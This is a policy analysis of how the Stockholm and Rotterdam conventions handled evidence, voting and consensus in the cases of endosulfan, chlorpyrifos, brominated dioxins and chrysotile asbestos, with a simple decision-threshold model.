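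Both sides had trouble producing their evidence. China complained that members could not examine the unpublished studies behind the proposal. India offered its own studies, but the drafting group could not check them because India had not supplied the full papers. India's expert said nobody could expect him to supply them, although the meeting's invitation had asked members to bring copies of any new research. In practice, whoever made a claim had to document it, much as the International Court of Justice later held in *Pulp Mills*.

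By Friday the members had not reached consensus on any of the criteria. Arndt suggested trying again the next year, but Sweden and a dozen others wanted a vote. India argued that the two-thirds rule covered only "recommendations", and that passing a chemical through screening was a decision. The treaty does use that word, but the legal adviser rejected India's reading, which would have let a single member stop any proposal before the committee was ready to recommend anything. The motion passed by 21 votes to 0, with three abstentions. India and China refused to take part, but if they had voted against it, 21 votes out of 26 would still have been more than two-thirds.

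IISD's reporters traced part of the disagreement to different views of the burden of proof. Some members treated screening as a test of whether endosulfan was a persistent organic pollutant. Others thought the criteria only had to indicate that it probably was one, with a full assessment to follow. Canada's expert took the second view, which fits the structure of Article 8 better, because the risk profile would be largely redundant if screening had already settled the matter.

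### The risk profile, October 2009

India opened the next meeting by calling the 2008 vote "null and void", according to IISD's *Briefing Note on the 5th Meeting of the POPRC* (2009). The draft risk profile concluded that endosulfan was likely to cause significant harm to people and the environment. By then 60 countries had banned it. Martin Scheringer, a Swiss researcher, presented a model of how endosulfan moves through the environment, which let the committee check emissions, chemical properties and field measurements against one another. India's expert walked out of the drafting group, saying it was ignoring his information. The remaining members wrote up his position as an alternative conclusion that the gaps in the data, especially on health, were too large.

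Switzerland then cited the certainty clause in favour of proceeding. Sierra Leone, supported by Japan and Ghana, wanted another year to fill the gaps in the science. Arndt proposed a compromise in which the committee would accept the risk profile, add wording about the lack of full certainty and keep collecting data on toxicity. Japan changed its position and supported this, as did Thailand, Mauritius, Jordan and Morocco. India did not, and questioned whether the committee had any legal basis for filling scientific gaps during a stage meant for costs and controls.

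The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee voted 22 to 1, with three abstentions, to proceed. Its decision, *POPRC-5/5*, acknowledges that the information on human health is "not fully conclusive" but finds "evidence suggesting the relevance of some effects on humans". It cites the Convention's clause on scientific certainty in the same sentence that finds endosulfan likely to lead to significant harm. The clause thus helped to justify the finding as well as governing what happens afterwards.

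The committee claimed more than it needed to by citing "human health and environmental effects" in its decision, since the treaty requires a finding of effects on health "and/or" the environment. A finding on the environment alone would have been enough and would have avoided most of the dispute about health data. India's objection about timing also had some merit, because the committee found harm to health likely while asking for more evidence of it. The following year, a drafting group examined new health information from three observers and concluded that the finding still stood.

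### The recommendation and the manufacturers, October 2010

By the third stage, the debate had shifted to alternatives and exemptions. The United States, Brazil, Japan and South Korea announced that they were ending endosulfan use, according to IISD's *Summary report, 11–15 October 2010* (2010). Most members wanted endosulfan listed in Annex A with exemptions for particular uses. Argentina, Zambia and Cambodia preferred the milder Annex B, and New Zealand wanted Annex A with no exemptions. All four eventually accepted the majority's position, though Argentina, Zambia and Cambodia stressed the need for financial and technical help. The committee then voted 24 to 0, with five abstentions, to recommend the listing. *India holds on to Endosulfan*, by the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research and campaign group, lists Germany, Ghana, Nigeria and China as abstaining, so the fifth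 was presumably India.

| Meeting | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | Consider the proposal? | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| October 2008 | Does endosulfan pass screening? | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| October 2009 | Hold a vote? | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| October 2009 | Adopt the risk profile and proceed? | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| October 2010 | Hold a vote? | 17 | 2 | 10 |
| October 2010 | Recommend listing with exemptions? | 24 | 0 | 5 |

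In 2009 and 2010, more members supported the proposal once voting began than had been willing to hold a vote. Karl Tupper, a Pesticide Action Network campaigner posting from Geneva, wrote that members were reluctant to vote because they thought countries were more likely to comply with decisions made by consensus, and because being outvoted embarrassed a country.

Manufacturers could not vote, but their representatives attended and spoke as observers. In 2008 CropLife International, a pesticide industry association, said that the European proposal should have compared the doses that cause harm with the amounts found in remote places. This was a sensible request, and two years later the committee added such a comparison to its risk profile for HBCD, a flame retardant, though some members warned that these comparisons could mislead. Other interventions were less helpful. The International Stewardship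 Centre, an industry body, told the 2010 meeting that the American government and industry had found too little information to determine whether endosulfan disrupts hormones. An American observer replied that the government had not finished reviewing the question.

Campaigners suspected that industry was also working through governments. In 2008 the International POPs Elimination Network, a coalition of campaign groups, complained of a conflict of interest "in plain sight of the Committee". India's expert answered that he represented the environment ministry, not industry. A more specific accusation concerned a 2001 report by an institute working for the Plantation Corporation of Kerala. The institute reported no endosulfan in any of the blood samples it took in Kasaragod, a district in south-west India. *Endosulfan*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, says the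 magazine's own investigation in 2004 found that the institute had detected residues in human blood and left them out of the final report. If so, people with a reason to leave gaps in the health data were partly responsible for them. The magazine also quoted a suspicion that industry officials had ghost-written a later report from Gujarat. The suspicion was based on the report's use of the industry's language, which is weak evidence of who wrote it.

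### The COP and the exemptions

When the COP met in Geneva in April 2011, India asked for data on safer alternatives, a decision by consensus, and money for countries' existing obligations before the COP added new ones, according to Down To Earth's *India softens its stand on endosulfan*. Several European countries were pressing for a vote, the Deccan Herald reported, while the chief minister of the Indian state of Kerala was demanding an immediate ban. An Indian agriculture minister had already said there was no evidence that endosulfan damaged health, citing an official committee that had found no conclusive proof. The certainty clause is meant to prevent inconclusive evidence from being treated as no evidence.

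India's position weakened during the week. Down To Earth's *Endosulfan banned, conditionally* cites observers who said that India had circulated a draft statement on behalf of the Asia-Pacific countries suggesting that endosulfan posed no health hazard, and that Bahrain, Qatar and Jordan had objected. China, also a major producer, supported a conditional ban. India then insisted on consensus because it feared being isolated in a vote. On 29 April the parties listed endosulfan in Annex A without a vote, with exemptions for named crop-pest combinations.

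For the uses they cover, the exemptions shift the burden of proof from endosulfan's opponents, who had to argue their case while sales continued, to those who want to keep using it. A country has to register for an exemption, and the registration expires five years after the listing takes effect unless the COP extends it for up to another five years. A country that wants to keep its exemption must submit a report "justifying its continuing need". Once no country is registered for a particular use, no country can register for it again.

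### Why the listing succeeded

India failed to stop the Stockholm Convention's ban on endosulfan mainly because the treaty's review committee could decide by vote. If the committee had needed consensus, India could have stopped the proposal at screening in 2008, whatever the treaty said about scientific certainty. Endosulfan's record under the Rotterdam Convention supports this, because India was able to hold up a milder control there during the same years. That treaty requires exporters of a listed chemical to respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept it, but does not ban the chemical. Its COP can list a chemical only by consensus. In October 2008 three countries, including India, blocked endosulfan's listing, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat (2008). Down To Earth's *India scuttles curb on endosulfan* (2009) reports that in March 2009, 28 of the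 29 members of the treaty's review committee supported listing and only India opposed it.

The certainty clause probably changed fewer votes. Of the members who backed Arndt's compromise in 2009, only Japan, Mauritius, Jordan and Morocco had not already spoken in favour of proceeding. Even if the wording about certainty won over all four, and they would otherwise have abstained, the motion would still have had 18 of the 26 votes, just over two-thirds. The committee's treatment of two other chemicals suggests the same. It adopted the risk profile for HBCD by consensus in 2010 and concluded that it did not need to invoke precaution. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, stalled at the same stage from 2007 onwards because members disagreed about whether they did harm in remote regions. Supporters of listing could invoke the clause throughout, but the parties did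 not list the chemicals until 2017.

Even so, the clause gave members who were uneasy about the health data a respectable reason to proceed, and it meant India had to argue that the evidence was poor, not just incomplete. Without it, the committee might have begun to demand more studies each year, especially as its members disliked voting.

The exemptions mattered most at the COP, where they helped turn a vote that India expected to lose into an agreement it could accept. In the committee, the proposal could have survived without the three countries that had wanted Annex B, since 21 of 29 votes would have been enough. The exemptions lower F, the loss from a false alarm, for the countries with most to lose. A government might assign a loss of 45 to a false alarm and 5 to a missed hazard, so that it wants 90% certainty before listing. If exemptions for its main crops reduce the loss from a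 false alarm to 5 but leave half the harm in place, listing prevents a loss of only 2.5, and the threshold falls to 5/(5 + 2.5), or about 67%. The exemptions make agreement easier but allow some harm to continue, which is one reason to give them an expiry date.

F was falling for other reasons too. The number of countries that had banned endosulfan or were phasing it out rose from 60 in 2009 to 81 by the time of the COP. Each country that managed without it weakened the claim that farmers depended on it and left fewer governments with a reason to object. The voting rule might not have been enough a decade earlier, when more of the voting countries would have been using endosulfan.

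India's procedural objections were mostly attempts to turn a minority position into a veto, and they were inconsistent. In 2008 its expert insisted that the committee had no power to postpone a decision, but in 2009 he asked for a postponement. India had a better case on substitutes. It pointed out that the committee knew little about whether the chemicals that would replace endosulfan were themselves persistent or toxic, and Argentina's expert said that farmers would need much larger volumes of many of them. Arndt replied that the evaluation collected information and was not a risk assessment of alternatives. He described the procedure accurately, but the procedure left an important part of F unmeasured. Applicants under the London Protocol have to compare dumping with the alternatives before getting a permit, whereas the Stockholm committee could recommend a ban without a similar comparison.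 The exemptions only partly made up for this, by giving farmers more time.

India also had less to lose from being outvoted than its resistance suggests. Like China, it is among the states that are bound by a new listing only once they ratify it. VanderZwaag calls this option a "loophole", and it does weaken the treaty where production is concentrated. But it also makes majority voting easier to accept, because the majority can adopt a rule for itself without imposing it on the countries that voted against it.

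## Chlorpyrifos and brominated dioxins: the same rule in a committee that seeks consensus

The committee that outvoted India over endosulfan can still vote, but its members dislike doing so. A history of its reviews in *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025), from IISD's Earth Negotiations Bulletin, mentions majority votes only for endosulfan. When members cannot agree, they usually defer the chemical to the next year's meeting, and a deferral has the same effect as a rejection while it lasts.

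The COP has listed all 22 chemicals that the committee has recommended, so a government that wants to prevent a listing has its best chance in the committee. There, one or two members can hold up a decision that needs consensus. The reviews of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, and of brominated dioxins, a family of toxic by-products, both stalled at this stage. Each time, the committee asked for more evidence linking long-distance transport to harm.

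### Chlorpyrifos and a deferral that cost no time

Chlorpyrifos passed screening in January 2022. That September the committee deferred a draft risk profile because some members questioned how severe the adverse effects were. It then asked governments for more data. The British government passed the request on in its *Request for information on substances proposed as Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs) 2022* (2022), which sought information on "adverse effects resulting from the long-range transport of chlorpyrifos". The committee wanted evidence of what chlorpyrifos does after air and water have carried it elsewhere, which is harder to find than evidence that an insecticide is toxic.

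The committee adopted a revised risk profile in October 2023 and recommended listing in September 2024. The wording of the request shows where the evidence was lacking, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's history does not identify a finding that filled the gap. The extra year improved the decision only if new submissions persuaded the doubters, who may instead have decided on a second look that much the same evidence was good enough.

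The deferral probably did not delay the listing. The COP meets every two years. The committee meets once a year, and needs one meeting for the risk profile and at least one more for controls and costs. If it had adopted the profile in September 2022, the earliest it could have recommended listing was October 2023, months after that year's COP. The next COP was in 2025, when the parties listed chlorpyrifos. The committee adopted risk profiles for two groups of industrial chemicals, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, in 2022, a year before the one for chlorpyrifos, and the parties still did not list them until 2025.

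### The exemptions of 2025

The parties put the three chemicals in Annex A, for elimination, but allowed more exemptions than the committee had recommended. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, most of the added uses were ones the committee had not known about when it made its recommendation or had reviewed and judged unnecessary. The parties also reopened the listing of UV-328, a plastic additive, to exempt its use in aircraft sealants.

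When the committee met in Rome that autumn, members disagreed about what had gone wrong. Timo Seppälä of Finland said that several countries had examined their own uses only after the committee had finished, and that some sectors, such as defence, had not provided information. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon thought the COP had corrected the committee's mistake of ignoring evidence for some exemptions in 2024. The campaign network IPEN said that governments had added many of the exemptions "just in case".

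Manufacturers have trouble finding out which chemicals they use. A car can have 9,000 components, and many suppliers do not disclose what the parts contain until a law requires it. An aerospace association told the committee that its members' first internal reviews tend to find many uses of a chemical, and that the number falls as they talk to suppliers. A government that first consults industry shortly before a COP will therefore hear about more uses than exist.

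The burden of proof on a government seeking an exemption is light. An American observer pointed out that the convention does not require parties to justify why they need one. A country has to justify an exemption only if it later wants to extend it, as with endosulfan. An observer from South Africa wanted applicants to present evidence that they had assessed several alternatives, which would bring the procedure closer to the London Protocol's permits.

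An exemption for a use that turns out not to exist does little harm, because nobody will take it up. Exemptions are much harder to defend when they cover real uses that the committee had already reviewed and found unnecessary. In those cases the parties had evidence and set it aside, so asking industry for information earlier, as several members suggested, would not have helped.

### What the committee knew about brominated dioxins

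Dioxins and furans are by-products of burning and of industrial processes that involve heat. The convention has covered the chlorinated ones since 2001, in its annex on unintentional releases. Switzerland proposed adding related compounds in which bromine replaces some or all of the chlorine. These compounds form, for example, when people burn waste in the open or when factories process or recycle plastics that contain brominated flame retardants. The proposal passed screening in 2024, as the POPs Review Committee's *Draft risk profile* records.

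In theory, up to 4,200 of these compounds are possible, differing in the number and position of their bromine and chlorine atoms. Scientists have data on only some of them. Andreas Buser, the Swiss member who drafted the risk profile, told the October 2025 meeting that compounds with four to eight of these atoms definitely persist in the environment, those with two or three probably do, and those with one probably do not.

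Buser relied largely on read-across, which estimates the toxicity of an untested compound from that of a well-studied relative. The method requires reason to think that the two compounds act on the body in the same way. An Austrian observer said the draft provided this, since it contained evidence that brominated and chlorinated dioxins bind to the same receptor. Such evidence is good support for predicting the kind of harm, but weaker support for predicting the dose that causes it, because two compounds can act on the same receptor with very different strength. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, said that read-across could introduce uncertainties, and an observer from China noted that some of the compounds have low toxicity.

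The case for long-range transport rested on models of movement through the air and on plastic debris that carries the compounds, including debris swallowed by migratory animals. The committee had accepted plastic as a route for two earlier additives. A Russian observer rejected the use of models in place of experiments, and Xiao called the evidence indirect. Several members also cited field evidence, saying that the compounds had been found in remote parts of Sweden and Finland.

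### The argument over who had to prove what

On the last day of the meeting, 3 October, many members wanted to adopt the risk profile and move on to controls. Xiao, Amit Raj of India and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives objected that the evidence was not convincing. Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia asked the objectors for evidence that the criteria were not met, and later said that they had none. Xiao answered that the "burden of proof" lay with those who wanted the chemical to move forward.

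Xiao had the better reading of the treaty. Even with the certainty clause, supporters have to persuade the committee that harm is likely. Munyinda's demand would be more reasonable if objectors had to answer only after supporters had made a fairly good case. This is close to what Foster proposed for international courts.

But the two members differed mainly over the standard of proof. Xiao said he did not deny long-range transport or harm to health, but found the evidence too weak. Supporters admitted that the data were patchy but thought them good enough. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily report describes members asking one another how conclusive a profile had to be, a question the treaty's word "likely" did not settle.

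The objection that the data were fragmented was valid, and Buser conceded it, but it supported a narrower listing better than a deferral. Members had agreed in earlier discussions that the compounds with four to eight bromine or chlorine atoms met the criteria, and an American observer had suggested limiting the proposal to those. The options that the chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, summarized on the final day all concerned timing rather than scope.

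Xiao also wanted to rule out local sources. Some of the most alarming evidence comes from places near a source. In IPEN's *Chemical review panel delays action highly toxic substances threatening health and environment*, a researcher from the environmental group Arnika says that one egg from near an electronic-waste site in Ghana would exceed the tolerable intake for a year. Such an egg is strong evidence of local pollution, which Ghana could act against by itself, but not of pollution that crosses oceans. Xiao and Raj wanted an estimate of the risk that the compounds pose specifically because they travel. The treaty's text partly supports them, since it requires the harm to occur "as a result of" long-range transport.

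Hardly any chemical could pass such a test. Long-standing members told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that it was nearly impossible to trace the whole chain from transport to exposure to injury, and one could recall only one listed chemical for which the evidence was conclusive. The committee normally looks at persistence, accumulation, transport and toxicity separately. If a chemical has all four properties, the committee infers that it will harm people and wildlife far away. One participant worried that asking for evidence of the whole chain this time would suggest that every later proposal needs it too.

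Xiao's complaint about the lack of studies on cancer in humans was weaker because, as Seppälä pointed out and Dawson confirmed, harm to the environment is enough by itself. Raj quoted the statement that "little is known about these substances" from studies that were not in the draft and that the other members had not seen, so Dawson would not let the meeting discuss them. Under the certainty clause, the committee should in any case expect statements that little is known.

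The objectors' most interesting argument, made by Xiao, was that measures against chlorinated dioxins already deal with the brominated ones, and that monitoring them separately would be very costly for little added benefit. Supporters used the same overlap to argue that listing would be cheap. In the threshold formula, the overlap reduces both the loss from a false alarm, F, and the loss from a missed hazard, M. If existing controls already account for nine-tenths of both the expense and the benefit, F falls from 5 to 0.5, M falls from 50 to 5, and the threshold is still about 9%. But if expensive monitoring raised F to 2, the threshold would be 2/7, or about 29%. Xiao's argument therefore depends on what monitoring costs, which the committee is supposed to consider only at the next stage.

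### Fifteen in favour, three against, and no vote

Dawson suggested either deferring the risk profile or adopting it while collecting more information, with the option of amending it later. Fifteen members from all five United Nations regional groups spoke in favour of adoption on those terms, including Canada, Japan, Argentina, Eswatini and Poland. The proposal resembled the compromise on endosulfan that the committee had passed by vote in 2009.

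Nobody forced a vote this time. Xiao opposed voting and said the committee should adopt all its decisions by consensus. He even objected when Dawson offered members a choice, because it might look like a vote. Raj asked how the committee could adopt something without consensus, and what would happen if the missing information never arrived. He cited the deferral of chlorpyrifos as a precedent. Dawson agreed that there was a precedent, concluded that there was no consensus and proposed deferring the decision for a year, which the committee did.

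Supporters would very likely have won a vote. They needed two-thirds of the members voting, and 15 of the 18 members who had taken a side (83%) were in favour. Even if all thirty members present had voted, supporters would have needed only five of the twelve who had not taken a side. By choosing not to vote, the majority let the three most doubtful members set the standard of proof. The usual worry about compliance after a vote applies less to a listing that, by the supporters' own account, would require few new measures.

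Accounts of the disagreement differ. Lamin Jaiteh of the Gambia, who chaired the drafting group, reported that members could not agree on whether the evidence met the criteria for transport and for harm to human health. Buser said that all but one member accepted every criterion, and that this member disagreed about human health. The secretariat's press release, BRS Conventions' *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), reports agreement on all the criteria but not on whether global controls were warranted. If the press release is right, the remaining dispute was largely about whether action was worthwhile, and more toxicity studies were unlikely to settle it.

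### What further research could settle

Before the deferral, Munyinda asked Raj and Xiao what information would satisfy them. Raj referred to the convention, and Xiao mentioned human cancer studies and local sources. Neither said what result would be enough. The countries that wanted to resume dumping radioactive waste in 1985 had a similar problem, but in their case the missing finding kept a ban in place.

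The committee set up a working group to revise the profile, especially on the link between long-range transport and harm to people. This was an odd priority, because harm to the environment would have been enough. It is also unclear who would do the research. Nobody sells brominated dioxins, so no company has a commercial reason to study them, and the convention's own monitoring programme measures only chemicals that are already listed. In a separate discussion about industrial uses, Xiao himself observed that data are easier to collect once the law requires people to disclose them.

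The Stockholm Convention's *Information pursuant to POPRC-21* (2025) lists Canada and El Salvador among those that sent information by the December deadline. The POPs Review Committee circulated a revised draft in February 2026, and the profile was on the agenda for its meeting in Rome on 21–25 September. The Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)* announces a briefing on the outcomes but does not state them, so it is unclear whether the committee adopted the profile or deferred it again.

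According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, the same agenda included two brominated flame retardants that are widely used in plastics. Norway had proposed DBDPE and the European Union had proposed TBPH. Some participants in 2025 had suspected that these flame retardants were the "real problem", because one way to reduce brominated dioxins is to restrict the flame retardants that produce them. The suspicion is plausible but rests on remarks by unnamed participants. If it is right, some governments were counting the cost of later restrictions on plastics as part of F, and would have wanted strong evidence even if the listing itself cost little.

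### The cost of waiting

Unlike the chlorpyrifos deferral, this one delayed the earliest possible listing. With a risk profile in 2025, the committee could have made a recommendation in 2026 for the COP to consider in 2027. A profile adopted in September 2026 leads to a recommendation in late 2027 at the earliest, after that year's COP, so the parties could not list the compounds before 2029, two years later. The 2027 meeting will have no new chemicals to list.

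Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, the industrial chemicals whose review stalled over harm in remote regions, are the main cautionary example of repeated deferrals. The committee agreed to draft a risk profile in 2006 but recommended listing only in 2016. The review of medium-chain paraffins, a closely related group, took less than three years.

| Chemical | Passed screening | Recommended | Listed |
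|---|---|---|---|
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | 2016 | 2017 |
| Endosulfan | 2008 | 2010 | 2011 |
| Chlorpyrifos | January 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins | January 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Brominated dioxins | 2024 | | 2029 at the earliest |

The committee moved faster on the medium-chain group partly because it had already worked through the short-chain group. Still, a comparable question did not need ten years the second time, and no global control applied to the short-chain chemicals during those ten years.

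A version of the threshold formula gives a rough idea of how long a committee should be willing to wait. A false alarm still counts as a loss of 5 and a missed hazard as a loss of 50. This version assumes that the harm builds up evenly over 25 years, or 2 a year, and that research during the wait will settle whether the chemical is harmful. If p is the probability of harm, listing at once has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 5. Waiting n years has an expected loss of p × 2n, because a harmful chemical keeps doing damage during the wait.

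Listing at once and waiting two years are equally good when p is 5/9, or about 56%. When p is higher, the committee should list at once, even though better evidence is coming. For a ten-year delay, the threshold is 20%. A deferral that adds no delay, as with chlorpyrifos, is worthwhile whenever there is some chance of learning that the chemical is harmless.

These figures overstate the benefit of deferral, because they assume that the research succeeds. If it cannot settle the question, waiting does just as much harm and brings no benefit. Persistent chemicals also stay in the environment after emissions stop, so later controls cannot remove what builds up during the delay. The committee could keep most of the benefit of deferral by deferring once, for a stated piece of evidence, and then voting, as the treaty already allows.

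## Chrysotile asbestos: consensus and manufactured doubt under the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, the 1998 treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals under which India held up endosulfan, requires its member states to list chemicals by consensus. They cannot vote on a listing, as the committee that deferred brominated dioxins could have done. At ten meetings between 2006 and 2025, a few governments used the consensus rule to keep chrysotile, or white asbestos, off the list.

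Chrysotile is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers mix into cement sheets, pipes and other building materials. People who breathe in the dust can develop lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, often decades later. When governments first considered listing chrysotile in 2006, the treaty already listed all other forms of asbestos, according to Scoop's *UN-Backed Treaty Defers Decision On Status Of Deadly Form Of Asbestos*. But those forms were only a small share of production, since chrysotile made up about 94% of the world's total, as Scoop's *Three hazardous substances considered for UN treaty ‘watch list’* reported two years later.

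### What a listing does

When a chemical is listed in the treaty's Annex III, exporting countries must make sure that their companies respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it, a procedure called prior informed consent. Listing is not a ban, so a country that thinks it can use chrysotile safely may go on importing it. VanderZwaag describes a weaker rule for unlisted chemicals, under which a country that has banned a chemical at home must notify the importing country when it exports it. This rule does not cover chrysotile from countries that have not banned it.

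A listing should require little evidence, because it leaves importers free to choose. In the earlier example, a ban costs 5 if the chemical turns out to be harmless and avoids a loss of 50 if it is harmful. Suppose the consent procedure costs an importing country only 0.1 in paperwork and avoids a tenth of the harm, or 5. The threshold is then 0.1/5.1, so the country should want the listing if the probability of harm is above about 2%. A producing country that expects to lose 4 in exports and would suffer only 1 of the harm itself has a threshold of 4/5, or 80%. Because listing requires consensus, the producing country can block it whenever the probability of harm is below that higher threshold.

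### What the proposers have to prove

A chemical qualifies for review once governments in at least two of the treaty's seven regions have reported banning or severely restricting it to protect health or the environment. The Chemical Review Committee, the treaty's expert body, checks that each ban or restriction was based on a scientific risk evaluation. If measures from at least two regions pass, the committee recommends listing the chemical and drafts a guidance document for importers, and the COP then decides whether to list it.

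The committee does not have to establish for itself that the chemical is dangerous. According to the draft meeting report (Rotterdam Convention, 2025), one group of countries reminded the COP in 2025 that the treaty requires a review of the national bans against its criteria, not a comprehensive scientific assessment. In effect, the proposers have to prove that two governments had evidence and acted on it. This is a much lighter burden than under the Stockholm Convention, whose committee must find that significant harm is likely. The Rotterdam text touches on precaution only through a reference to the Rio Declaration in its preamble, and VanderZwaag calls it "nearly vacuous" on the subject. But precaution matters less here than in a treaty that bans chemicals, because the Rotterdam criteria already let importers benefit from other countries' evaluations.

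Poorer countries still struggle to meet the requirement for a risk evaluation. Many cannot run the tests or assemble a convincing dossier, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)*. By 2008, some 177 chemicals could not go forward because only one country had reported banning or severely restricting them.

It also gives opponents of a listing something legitimate to challenge. In 2025 CropLife International, the pesticide industry association, opposed listing the weedkiller paraquat. It argued that Malaysia had banned paraquat without a risk evaluation and that Mozambique had relied on a "tier-one", or preliminary, assessment, according to Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025), in *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*. Whether or not CropLife was right, its objection addressed the treaty's criteria for listing, unlike most objections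 to listing chrysotile.

### Ten meetings without a listing

Australia, Chile and the European Community had reported bans or severe restrictions on chrysotile, and at its first meeting, in February 2005, the Chemical Review Committee recommended listing it. The COP considered the recommendation in October 2006 but failed to agree. It did adopt a decision encouraging countries to use any available information when deciding on imports, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos*. The COP again failed to agree on listing in 2008, 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025.

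The COP agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria for listing, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The later disputes about evidence therefore concern a question the parties had already settled. Under the treaty, a national ban is properly founded only if it rests on a scientific evaluation of the risk. This weakens the possible objection that the parties agreed only that some bans were properly founded, not that chrysotile causes cancer.

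Canada and Russia were among the first opponents of listing. Canada was then exporting asbestos to developing countries and was severely criticised for it. By 2023 it had closed its mines and was speaking in favour of listing. Russia did not change its position, and *Rotterdam Convention Primer 2023* (2023), by the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, describes Russia as the leader of the opposition.

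In 2023 Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India, Pakistan and Zimbabwe opposed the listing. They cited a lack of up-to-date scientific literature showing that chrysotile harms workers' health, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 9 May 2023* (2023). Twenty-seven other countries and the European Union spoke in favour.

Two years later the objections were more varied. Allan and colleagues report that Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful, while Kazakhstan said the evidence was insufficient. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. Laos, Belarus, India and Kyrgyzstan said chrysotile was important to their economies. That makes seven countries, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary counts six opponents, perhaps because Zimbabwe asked only for a deferral. Pakistan, an opponent in 2023, was not among the objecting countries.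 Thirty-three countries and the European Union spoke in favour.

### Manufactured doubt and honest disagreement

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party creates or exaggerates to delay control. In the standard example, tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that questioned the link between smoking and cancer long after their own scientists had accepted it, as internal documents later showed. Some of the doubt may be justified, because the science nearly always has some real gap. A company can fund work on that gap, publicize it and present it as a reason to wait.

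From outside, honest disagreement can look much the same as manufactured doubt. India's expert in the endosulfan review had a large industry at home, but he was right that there were few data from the tropics. A party can be right or wrong whether or not it has an interest. Honest disagreement and manufactured doubt differ in what people believe and why they speak, and proving this usually takes internal documents or funding records. Observers at a COP have only the arguments to go on, but they can look at whether a party says what evidence would change its mind, applies the same standard to studies that favour it, and changes its position when the evidence changes.

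Russia and Kyrgyzstan's claim that there is no evidence fails these tests badly, because it contradicts findings that were already decades old when they spoke. The World Health Organization (WHO) had identified chrysotile as a human carcinogen before the COP first considered it. Its cancer research agency, IARC, places all forms of asbestos, including chrysotile, in its highest category, "carcinogenic to humans". A government could still argue about the size of the risk at low exposures, or about how well a particular factory controls its dust.

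The request for up-to-date studies is harder to satisfy, though it sounds more reasonable. Asbestos diseases commonly take twenty years or more to appear, so the strongest evidence always concerns people exposed long ago. A study of workers who started under today's conditions could not produce reassuring results before the 2040s. Working conditions would have changed again by then, so if the parties accepted the demand, the producers could repeat it indefinitely. Zimbabwe's request to wait for new evidence has the same problem, because Zimbabwe did not say what the evidence should be.

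Allan and colleagues also report that the industry's own organizations spoke as observers, under their own names, and not as members of national delegations. A Kazakh employers' confederation stressed the jobs in the chrysotile cement industry. An international trade union alliance with "Chrysotile" in its name said that workers knew how to use the material safely. The Chrysotile Association said there was no evidence of adverse effects from "high-density" chrysotile, which presumably means products such as cement sheets that bind the fibres tightly. An intact sheet releases few fibres, but the danger comes when builders cut it or when it breaks up in a demolition or a storm, and an importing country has to deal with the whole life of the product.

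The industry's most important argument is that people can use chrysotile safely under controlled conditions, but this is a weak reason not to list it. Controlled use depends on workers and importers knowing that the dust is dangerous and what precautions to take. The prior informed consent procedure exists to pass on this kind of information, so a company that believed in controlled use should have little objection to it.

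Solidar Suisse, a Swiss labour rights group, and some trade unions told the 2025 meeting that the industry uses the failure to list chrysotile as evidence that it is safe, and as a way to avoid health labels. If they are right, producers prevent a decision and then cite the lack of one to buyers, who may not know that the committee recommended listing in 2005. The accusation comes from opponents of the industry, but it is plausible, because few buyers would have reason to look up why a chemical is missing from an annex.

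Some governments blocked the listing without spreading doubt. Laos, Belarus and India openly gave an economic reason. That may be a poor reason to withhold information from other countries, but it does not misrepresent the science. Kyrgyzstan's position is more suspect because it gave both economic and scientific reasons, and a country that opposes a listing to protect its economy has a motive to find the evidence inadequate.

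Campaigners have exaggerated too. Union Aid Abroad, an Australian trade union group, told the same meeting that chrysotile is responsible for 70% of all occupational cancers, which is probably an estimate for all asbestos. Estimates of annual deaths also cover all asbestos-related disease, including some caused by forms that are already listed. WHO put the number at 90,000 or more in 2006, and the Australian Council of Trade Unions put it at more than 200,000 in 2025. These totals are evidence that asbestos is a very serious hazard, but they don't measure how much of the harm chrysotile causes.

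### The producers' better arguments

There is a real scientific question about fibre types. The other commercial forms of asbestos are amphiboles, a different mineral family whose fibres last longer in the lungs and are more potent causes of mesothelioma. Producers have long argued that regulators blame chrysotile for harm caused by amphiboles. Russia still insists on the distinction, and in 2025 it asked the secretariat to specify that the "asbestos" in a table of exports was amphibole, not chrysotile.

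Lower potency would justify a lower estimate of M, the loss from a missed hazard, but would not make chrysotile harmless. If it does only a tenth of the damage assumed above, listing it avoids a loss of 0.5 instead of 5, and the threshold rises from 2% to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. Given what WHO and IARC have concluded, the probability that chrysotile causes cancer is far higher. The argument about fibre types could matter in a debate over a ban, where F is large, but it is a weak objection to a duty to inform.

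Asbestos cement is cheap and durable, so a poor country may have good reason to worry about the cost of substitutes for roofing. Substitute fibres could also carry their own risks. The Chemical Review Committee had a WHO workshop report on these substitutes when it approved the guidance document in 2006, so it did not ignore the question. A government that finds the alternatives too expensive can still consent to imports after a listing.

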